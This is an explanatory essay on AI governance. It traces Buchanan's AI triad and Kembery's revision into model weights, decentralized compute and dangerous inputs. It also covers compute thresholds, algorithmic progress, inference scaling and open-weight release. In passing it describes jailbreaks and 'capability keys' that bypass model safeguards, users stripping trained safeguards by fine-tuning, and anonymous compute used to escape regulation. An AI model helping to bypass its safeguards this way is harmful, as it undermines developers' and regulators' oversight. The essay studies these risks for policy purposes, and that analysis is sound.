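# The AI triad of algorithms, decentralized compute and dangerous inputs as a guide to where AI governance should act

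## The AI triad and how it became a list of governance targets

The AI triad describes modern artificial intelligence in terms of three technical ingredients: algorithms, data and computing power. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar who later advised the Biden White House on AI, set it out in August 2020 in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Computer scientists had long divided machine learning this way, but Buchanan named the division and argued that it could help policymakers see which parts of the technology a government can influence.

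Four years later, Edward Kembery's Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), cited Buchanan's triad and changed it to algorithms, decentralized compute and dangerous inputs. Kembery offers these as targets for anyone trying to limit severe harm from AI.

Both lists belong to AI governance, which covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Both are hard to understand without some idea of how developers produce a model.

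### What goes into a model

Buchanan summarizes the field in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." In expert systems, the dominant approach of an earlier era, programmers wrote human knowledge into the machine in advance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on material from grandmasters. Developers of a machine-learning system instead write a procedure for learning and supply examples. The CSET report concentrates on deep learning, which relies on neural networks. These are long chains of simple calculations, arranged in layers, whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers.

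Buchanan's example is GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but the basic vocabulary has not changed.

OpenAI's engineers had to choose an architecture, the design that sets how many layers the network has, how they connect and what each one calculates. GPT-3 uses a form of the transformer, a 2017 architecture that underlies most large language models. An architecture does not set the values of the weights, or learned parameters, which are the network's adjustable numbers. GPT-3 has about 175 billion of them.

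Training sets the network's weights. The engineers assembled almost a trillion words and filtered them down to around 540 gigabytes of human writing. Software then gave the network a stretch of text, had it predict the next word, compared the prediction with the actual next word, and adjusted the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After a vast number of repetitions, the network could continue a news report or a poem in a particular poet's style. Some of its text convinced 88 percent of readers that a person had written it.

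Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, which leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) notes that fine-tuning typically takes much less compute than the original training.

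Compute is short for the computing power that training and inference use up. The usual measure is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is a total of such operations, not a speed. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* (2020), an article for Foreign Affairs that Al Majalla reprinted, Buchanan gave GPT-3's compute as the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second, kept up for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

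3.64 × 10¹⁸ per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times as much.

Generating a single answer, which is inference, takes far less compute than training. By a common rule of thumb, a network of this kind needs about two operations per weight to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. For GPT-3 that comes to 350 billion FLOP per token, so the model would have to produce roughly 900 billion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. Popular models do produce tokens on that scale. Sastry and colleagues judge that most AI compute already goes to inference, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 90 percent of its workload.

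A developer pays for the large training run once, and the run produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3's file is about 350 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary external drive. Anyone with a copy of the file, the architecture and suitable hardware can run or fine-tune the model without repeating the training.

### Buchanan's components and their levers

In the CSET report, Buchanan attaches different policy levers to each component. Better algorithms come from people, so governments need to educate, recruit and keep researchers, which makes visa rules part of AI policy. For data, governments can decide who may train on the records that only they hold, and under what conditions. Quality matters as well as quantity, because a system that learns from biased records will reproduce the bias. Comparing data to oil is misleading because data doesn't transfer freely from one purpose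 to another. Satellite images, for example, are no use for building a speech recognizer. For compute, the levers are chips and the machines that make them, and the strongest policy tool is export control.

The three components advance at different rates, and Buchanan held that priorities among them should change accordingly. A government that expects the next gains to come from new methods has reason to put visas for researchers first, but if it expects them to come from larger training runs, it should focus on chips.

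In 2020 he thought compute mattered most, and he argued for this in the Foreign Affairs article that summer. He wrote that policy debate focused on data and algorithms and treated processors as a boring commodity. By OpenAI's estimate, the compute behind top AI projects had grown by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018. If a phone battery that lasted one day in 2012 had improved at that rate, it would have lasted more than 800 years by 2018. The growth came partly from faster chips, and partly from engineers learning to train one system on many chips at once and to design chips specifically for machine learning.

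The geopolitical half of the argument depends on who makes the hardware. In Buchanan's assessment, China did well on data and had made strides in algorithms, but it imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced in China. The leading chip factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together controlled more than 90 percent of the market for chip-making equipment. Compute was therefore the one component that the United States and its allies could use to put pressure on China.

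He thought a ban on selling chips could backfire, because it removes foreign competition from the Chinese market and may help China build its own chip industry. He therefore considered limits on manufacturing equipment more promising, but thought time to impose them was running out. He also wanted cheaper compute for academics, few of whom could have afforded to train anything like GPT-3.

Much of this became policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that WIRED traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, and names Buchanan as one of them.

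Buchanan looked back on this in an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He had entered government in 2021 convinced by GPT-3 and the scaling laws (a 2020 finding that models improve predictably when trained with more compute) that compute was "the fulcrum". In the interview he still thought he had been right, but he wished he had restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, earlier and chip-making equipment more strictly. He was also blunter than in 2020 about the value of a lead in compute, saying that it gains time but that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points."

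Buchanan is assessing a policy he helped design, and he disclosed that he does some advising for Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. Models kept improving with scale, which supports his view that compute matters but doesn't show that the controls held. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that exports of chip-making equipment had doubled after the controls came in. Buchanan's attention had by then moved beyond chips. In the November/December 2025 issue of Foreign Affairs, he and Tantum Collins warned that "the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits" and called for a new bargain between the technology industry and the government. In the interview, he named energy, where China builds far faster, as another key factor in the competition.

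### From ingredients to places to intervene

The triad lists what AI needs, but early on it also began to serve as a list of places to regulate. At a CSET event in 2023, the research analyst Micah Musser introduced algorithms, data and compute as three places where policymakers can intervene. He then asked whether Washington had relied too heavily on compute.

Musser and his colleagues surveyed 533 AI researchers, most of them academics. Given twice the budget, more than half would choose to hire researchers or engineers, and only a fifth would choose to buy compute. Compute was also the least common reason they gave for dropping or changing a project, behind data and the availability of researchers. About 59 percent strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, the highest share for any factor listed, but compute had the lowest share as a driver of the next decade's.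 The survey is a good guide to what ordinary research groups lack but a poor one to the frontier, because the systems that used the most compute were nearly all language models and most of the field was working on something else.

Musser also said, as many users of the triad have, that it leaves out people. Talented researchers write the algorithms, large workforces label the data, and engineers design the chips. Sastry and colleagues draw the triad with human capital underneath all three inputs, and they point out that the transformer's inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers. Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model, and an Assessment of Current-State AI Regulation*, object to the omission on legal grounds. They argue that an AI system cannot bear liability, so a regulator has to be able to name the people and organizations that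 do.

Even so, the original meaning has persisted. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a primer for policymakers, Mittelsteadt (2024) explains the triad as data, microchips and algorithms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) uses data, algorithms and compute to discuss what countries need to develop AI suited to their own conditions. The phrase "AI triad" without an author's name almost certainly means Buchanan's.

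### Kembery's three targets

Kembery came to the triad through the success of compute as a lever. Chips are physical and countable, and a government can keep them from a buyer. Restricting data, algorithms or trained models is, as Sastry and colleagues put it, much more difficult. Policy aimed at risk had accordingly settled on large training runs in large data centers. Kembery calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and expects it to lose its grip as capable models get smaller, more widely shared and easier to modify. He then goes back to the triad to ask what else governance could take hold of, and names three things:

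- Algorithms are "the weights and architectures required to build dangerously capable systems".
- Decentralized compute means "the facilities for actors to access compute anonymously or bypass regulation".
- Dangerous inputs are "the information required to elicit dangerous capabilities without additional compute", or else to "bypass safeguards in powerful models".

If we assume GPT-3 was dangerous, it can illustrate how the three categories differ. Its 350-gigabyte file of weights and the design of its network fall under algorithms. Decentralized compute includes a marketplace that rents out strangers' processors without requiring buyers' names, where someone could fine-tune a stolen copy of the model. A dangerous input could be a set of instructions, posted on a forum, that gets the model to do something its developers didn't know it could do.

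Kembery has two terms for information of that last kind. A capability key brings out an unexpected capability without substantially more compute. A jailbreak gets a model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The same text could be both a capability key and a jailbreak.

Every item on the list differs from Buchanan's version, even algorithms, which kept its name. Sastry and colleagues use the term for the code that defines a model's architecture and training method, and treat the trained model as the result. Buchanan used it more loosely and described GPT-3 itself as an algorithm with 175 billion learned parameters. Kembery goes further and names the weights first. That fits his purpose, since someone intent on misuse wants the trained model and has little need for the code used to produce it. But it means that "governing algorithms" in his dissertation is mostly about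 who gets access to models and doesn't include visas for researchers.

Kembery's introduction puts data under a broader heading, "informational inputs", together with capability keys. When he later defines his targets, he keeps only the dangerous information, so the ordinary text that a model like GPT-3 learned from no longer has its own category.

Kembery narrowed the compute category to decentralized compute because existing rules were already aimed at large data centers. He would keep those rules, which he expects to remain important for the largest models. He focuses on the computing power they would miss, though he conceded in 2024 that the amount was still small. He compared 85 high-end chips on one decentralized marketplace with about 5,400 at a mid-sized AI company.

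| | Buchanan's triad (2020) | Kembery's triad (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help a state compete and protect its national security | Limit severe harm, from misuse or from failures of the models themselves |
| Algorithms | Methods of learning, which depend on talent | Weights and architectures of dangerous models |
| Data | A full component, with levers of access and rules | No category of its own; "dangerous inputs" takes its place |
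| Compute | All of it, with chips as the point of leverage | Only what lies outside effective oversight, since existing rules aim at large data centers |

Two of Kembery's three targets, model weights and dangerous information, are very easy to copy. They are much closer to what Sastry and colleagues called difficult to restrict than to what they recommended using to govern AI. Kembery concedes that once a jailbreak or capability key gets out, it is likely to spread, perhaps irreversibly, and he treats the weakness of information controls as a reason for caution about releasing models at all. He lists where the danger would be if his forecast is right, rather than where a government has the most power to act. He reports no experiments of his own to support the list, and asks for empirical work on how much each kind of access would add to what malicious and well-meaning users can do.

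The two texts differ in purpose more than the two men do. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a core job of government is to manage extreme risks that nobody else has an incentive to address, and gave bioterrorism and cyberattacks as examples. While he was in the White House, the administration used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national security, to make AI companies hand over their safety test results. One chief executive estimated that complying took one employee about one working day per year. President Trump has since repealed the requirement.

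## Why governance began with large data centers and where that may fail

Kembery wants governance to reach beyond large data centers, but he agrees that there were good reasons to begin there. Sastry and colleagues give the fullest account of those reasons: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips working together, and these need space and electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts that year. Satellite images reveal most such data centers, although an owner could put one underground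 or inside another industrial plant. The images can't show what the chips are computing, so a regulator also needs the owner's records.

A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A chip's operator can cut off a customer at any time, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another. Algorithms and data stop being excludable once they are published, because anyone can then copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

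Compute can be quantified because chips have known speeds. A regulator who knows how many chips an operator has can calculate how large a training run they allow, but nobody can do a similar calculation for a team of talented researchers. For example, a cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second needs 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real runs take longer because no cluster keeps up its top speed throughout.

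The supply chain has several points where one or two companies dominate. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers use.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that results, on each property:

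| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments, but they suggest that Kembery's program would be hard to carry out, because regulators cannot easily find or measure a trained model.

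Governments could regulate AI as they regulate most products, by policing how people sell and use it. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but consider them insufficient for the most severe risks, because a single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that nobody could find every copy. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could keep the option of halting AI development, Barnett (2026) similarly notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A regulator is therefore most likely to notice a model while its developer is training it.

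The gap that worries Kembery is partly deliberate, because Sastry and colleagues also advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone. They argue that monitoring it would intrude on people's privacy and burden the economy.

### Thresholds in law

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Because they rely on scaling laws, they let a regulator choose models for closer attention before anyone has tested them.

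The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The Act allows changes to the threshold but has no formula for making them. Officials can also classify a model on other grounds. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, points to a clause that permits "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

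President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, lowered to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered any data center with fast internal connections that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

State law has since filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. A revenue test spares small companies, but it could also exempt an obscure developer with a dangerous model.

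All these rules depend on developers' own figures. Ansari reviewed the European, federal US and British approaches and found that none included an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer had used. Cloud providers' billing records could help, and software can identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But researchers got that result with cooperative operators and haven't systematically tested the software on people trying to disguise their work.

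Supporters of thresholds see them as one tool among many. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler describe tests of a model's capabilities as a supplement. On this view, regulators use a threshold to decide which models to examine, then examine those models to find out which are dangerous.

### Kembery's argument

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument that Kembery makes is:

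1. Compute thresholds can contain dangerous capabilities only if those capabilities require large, visible amounts of compute.
2. The compute needed to reach a given capability is falling.
3. Capabilities also spread without large training runs, because people copy finished models and improve them.
4. Governance therefore needs targets besides large-scale compute.

He builds the case from five developments, which he calls pathways and abbreviates as SHADOW:

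- Small models reach dangerous capabilities with much less compute than leading developers use, which puts them below the thresholds and within many more people's budgets.
- Hidden models escape official notice. Some fall below a reporting threshold, some exceed it without anyone reporting them, and some come from another jurisdiction.
- Augmented models are finished models that someone has made more capable, or stripped of safeguards, by prompting or fine-tuning.
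- Decentralized processes draw on compute outside the big providers, either through open marketplaces or by spreading one model across many sites.
- Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download.

Kembery uses the small models as evidence that requirements are falling, and the augmented and open-weight models as evidence of spread. Decentralized processes matter because they could let a large training run go unseen. Hidden models are mostly what regulators would face if the other four developments went far enough, and Kembery acknowledges that they aren't a technology.

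Kembery expects regulators to see less, have far more to police, and be unable to reverse mistakes. He also objects to the word "frontier" because it draws attention only to the newest models. He argues that if people can keep improving old models, we should instead think of a high-water mark, with everything beneath it still potentially dangerous.

Kembery's evidence from 2024 was suggestive at best. Microsoft's Phi models matched or beat rivals with about twice as many parameters on some benchmarks. This shows that careful training can reduce the size a model needs to be, but it is little evidence about dangerous abilities. Kembery admitted that the timing was unclear and that progress in small models might level off.

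### Whether dangerous capabilities need large compute

Some dangerous capabilities probably never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used fewer than 10²³ operations in training, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. AlphaFold is valuable to medicine, but a similar tool trained on biological data might help someone design a pathogen. That risk is why the order set a lower threshold for biological models. Sastry and colleagues, who advocate compute governance, concede that compute rules can't reliably cover such specialized models and that other policies must deal with them. The condition in Kembery's first premise therefore already fails for narrow tools.

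General-purpose models are the harder case. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new and severe capabilities should appear in them first.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) challenged that reasoning in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointing to small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of its parameters. Over two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, more and more of the large models scored below the best small one. Hooker credits better data and training methods, including techniques applied after the main training run.

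Her comparisons are weaker evidence against thresholds than they seem. She compares models by their number of parameters, but thresholds are based on the number of operations, which also depends on how much text a developer uses. A small model trained on a lot of text can take far more compute than its size suggests. In the pairs she names, the better models were also newer, so the comparisons mostly show that methods improved over time, not that a small model can beat the best large model of its day.

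Hooker's doubts about prediction are harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but are a poor guide to when it will acquire a particular skill. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), which discusses Hooker's later essay *On the slow death of scaling*, repeats this distinction between training loss and performance on real tasks. Nobody can show that 10²⁵ FLOP is the right legal threshold without knowing which abilities appear at that level. Hooker found no justification for either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ in the policies that adopted them.

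Hooker also noted that larger models already produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, even far below either threshold. When she wrote, in July 2024, no deployed model met the US criterion. The thresholds were therefore a precaution against future harms, and she wanted governments to state which harms they had in mind. A regulator worried about biological weapons would need to look at different models than one worried about leaked personal data.

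### How fast the compute requirement is falling

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two collections of text, and fitted scaling laws that allowed for improvement over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a set performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

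*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists two similar estimates alongside the eight-month figure: a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3x a year based on the prices of open models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, gives a much higher estimate. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that were the most compute-efficient of their time, and finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Part of the difference arises because this estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, while Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training. Part may be error, because developers increasingly tune models to do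 well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models may owe their scores to more compute at inference. Still, catch-up progress is the right thing to measure here, because governments can use it to estimate how soon others could match a capability that a leading developer already has.

Barnett's 2026 paper gives the whole range, from 3 to 60 times a year. What this means for a threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. For the requirement to drop to 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, it has to fall by a factor of 100:

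years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

At 3 times a year, this gives 4.61 ÷ 1.10, or about 4.2 years. At 60 times a year, it gives 4.61 ÷ 4.09, or about 1.1 years.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A government could pass and enforce a law in four years but would struggle to do so in thirteen months, which is less time than Executive Order 14110 was in force.

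Costs fall faster than compute requirements because chips improve too. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, or grown about 1.4 times a year. Combined with the 3-times estimate, this makes a given capability about 4.2 times cheaper each year and more than a thousand times cheaper after five. This is consistent with a projection Kembery cites from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that a model matching the best of 2024 would cost about as much to train in 2029 as a family car.

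Calculations like these assume a steady rate that applies to everyone, and there are reasons to doubt both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. For very small models, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together improved efficiency only about 7.9 times over the LSTM, an older network design. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved less than hardware did. At the compute levels of 2023, by contrast, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer made up 72 percent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

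This is partly good news for Kembery's argument, because if the largest gains go to people who already have a lot of compute, hobbyists benefit less than the average rate implies. But the low-end measurements cover models trained with at least ten million times less compute than a 10²⁴ FLOP run, so they give little reassurance about a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group. The same results suggest that progress comes in jumps, so a threshold might work for years and then become obsolete after a single change of architecture.

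Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats all these numbers with caution. Almost all the evidence suggests that the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch AI also suspects that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the progress. If so, Kembery needs the data category he dropped, because well-chosen ordinary training text could lower the compute requirement more than anything else, and such text is hard to call a dangerous input.

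Even the lowest of these estimates supports the premise that compute requirements are falling. The dispute is over how much time the fall leaves.

### What efficiency does for the largest developers

The main counterargument to Kembery's dissertation comes from a paper he cites. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that a more efficient method helps everyone who can use it, including the developers with the most compute.

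Their model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations b, which depends on hardware prices. Those operations produce a performance p, which depends on the algorithms:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance, so everyone's best model gets better.

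If a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, improving efficiency brings a new capability within reach of the large developer first, the company later and the individual last. By the time the individual has it, the large developer has moved well beyond it. New dangers therefore tend to appear first in the models of a few companies with very large data centers, and regulators can watch those companies.

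Training budgets have grown, which strengthens the reply. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, or roughly quadrupled each year. A developer with the same compute every year would have gained only from better algorithms, while the leaders also gained from more compute, so the gap between them widened even as both improved.

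Pilz and colleagues claim only that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". During that time, governments can test the new models, warn those at risk and build defenses. A company with a stronger model might find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This may not work in biology, where even an excellent protein predictor might not lead to a cure for a toxin designed with the help of a somewhat weaker one. In that case, Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA.

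Much therefore depends on whether a danger is relative or absolute. A danger is relative when attackers and defenders compete, as in much of cybersecurity, and a defender who stays ahead can hold off an attacker whose tools keep improving. It is absolute when a fixed level of skill is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the leaders' advantage makes no difference once that skill takes little compute to reach. The reply from Pilz and colleagues works well for relative dangers. For absolute dangers, it offers a delay of about one to four years against someone with a hundredth of the leader's compute, according to the calculation above.

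The useful part of the delay could be shorter. Developers don't always find everything their models can do, and some capabilities are discovered only after many people have access. The compute requirement begins to fall when the first capable model exists, even if no one has noticed what it can do.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognized handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and further investment barely improves it. If some dangerous task has a similar ceiling, smaller developers will catch up, and the leaders will have no stronger model to use for defense.

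### Where to put the threshold

One way a fixed threshold becomes outdated is that more models cross it as the largest training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. The yearly increase is also growing, and a small regulator could not examine so many models closely. Ansari describes a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

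If a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP now takes 10²⁴, a threshold meant to cover it has to come down. Barnett draws this conclusion for the strict regime he studies. A lower threshold covers more of the older dangerous capabilities that now need less compute, but it also brings in many harmless models and small developers. Raising the threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable but miss those older capabilities.

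Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of newly released models, together with a risk index that combines several measures. The adjustment would keep the number of covered models in proportion to the field. But because the threshold would rise with the frontier, it would do nothing about a dangerous capability that had become common. The index is more promising because it could include direct tests of what a model can do. Regulators would need reliable tests, and someone would have to decide which of many thousands of small models to test.

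Any rule based on FLOP also invites workarounds. Hooker complains that existing policies leave out details of how to count FLOP. Fenwick describes a developer who trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller "student", which could be nearly as capable while its own total stays under 10²⁵. The EU can still classify the student on other grounds, but a law with only a compute threshold would not cover it.

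### Compute spent after training

Thresholds apply to the compute used to make a model, but reasoning models, which spend much longer working on each answer, can also gain a great deal from compute at inference. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, scored higher on a difficult mathematics test when it used more inference compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, works out what this could do to thresholds. He suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with far more:

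24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8, or close to 10²⁷ FLOP

Such a model would be well below every general threshold in force but perform like one well above them. Ord cautions that in early 2025 many techniques reached a plateau, beyond which extra inference compute achieved nothing. Raising that plateau took skilled research, but it was rising quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The gains are greatest on tasks where a solution is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

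Including inference in the rules is awkward because a threshold would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as how its developer made it. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training equips them to benefit from long reasoning. He thinks this might save the approach, though the rules would be more complicated and have fewer clear boundaries.

Heavy inference also works against Kembery's forecast in one respect. If a model is dangerous only when it runs on a lot of hardware, anyone who steals or downloads its weights still has to pay for that hardware. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become less dangerous and stolen weights less valuable. Barnett likewise thinks that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

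This protection depends on how many answers an attacker needs. A 1,000-token answer from a model the size of GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand such answers take 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly an hour's work for a single H100 chip at its top speed. An attacker running thousands of long cyberattacks at once would need a data center, but one who needed help with only a few difficult steps would not.

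Developers can also use large amounts of inference during training. A reasoning model produces many solutions, software or another model picks out the best, and the developer trains the next model on them. Ord thinks this could restart the growth of large training runs, which would suit training-compute thresholds, but that repeated rounds could also make capabilities rise faster than regulators can follow.

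### Spread without a new training run

Pilz and colleagues first assume, for simplicity, that people have only the AI capabilities they can train themselves, and then drop that assumption. Customers can use a leading model through its developer's service, where the developer can still apply safeguards and cut off their access. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, the developer loses that control. The delay of one to four years also disappears, because nobody has to wait for training to become cheaper.

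The spread of finished models is the most serious part of Kembery's case, because a model can be copied in an afternoon, while falling compute requirements give some warning. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around one terabyte, and doubts that a government could ever prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. People can also improve the models they copy. Kembery cites an estimate that techniques applied to a finished model can match 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1 percent of the cost.

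Large data centers are still a reasonable place for regulators to look. According to Barnett in 2026, relatively few of them hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and developers would struggle to train a frontier model anywhere else. Kembery proposes adding other targets while keeping this one, and his premises support that. Regulators who watch the largest training runs can learn early that a dangerous model exists, but what happens next depends on who can obtain its weights.

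## Governing model weights and architectures

Kembery's first target, algorithms, includes model weights, architectures and training methods. A government would have to handle weights very differently from the other two, because weights are a file that a company can secure or license and a thief can steal, while architectures and training methods are ideas that spread through papers, code and people who change jobs.

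| | Unreleased weights | Published weights | Architectures and training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds them | The developer, and any cloud company that runs the model | Anyone who has downloaded them | Researchers and engineers |
| What control is possible | Security, export rules, limits on what customers can do | Licenses, takedowns by hosting sites, laws against particular uses | Trade secrecy, publication norms, legal limits on research |
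| Can anyone undo a release? | Yes for customers' access, no after a theft | No | No |

### Degrees of release

A developer can choose among several levels of release between fully closed and fully open. Kembery draws on a 2023 scale by the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman, which has six levels, though Kembery counts five. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model to itself. It can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, when it published a small version in February and the largest in November. It can host the model on a website, or let customers' software send requests through an application programming interface (API). It can offer the weights for download. At the fully open end, it also publishes the training data and code.

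The step from offering a model through an API to letting users download it matters most, because the developer can then never again monitor use, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

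Taking a model down from a hosting site doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Kembery gives the example of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on racist hate speech, which users had downloaded nearly 1,500 times before it disappeared from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Licenses are weak for a similar reason. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license expressly prohibits.

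Structured access is the main alternative to publishing weights. Kembery adopts Toby Shevlane's account of it, in which the developer lets people use the tool without giving them "enough information to create a modified version". Kembery also repeats the comparison of structured access to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building.

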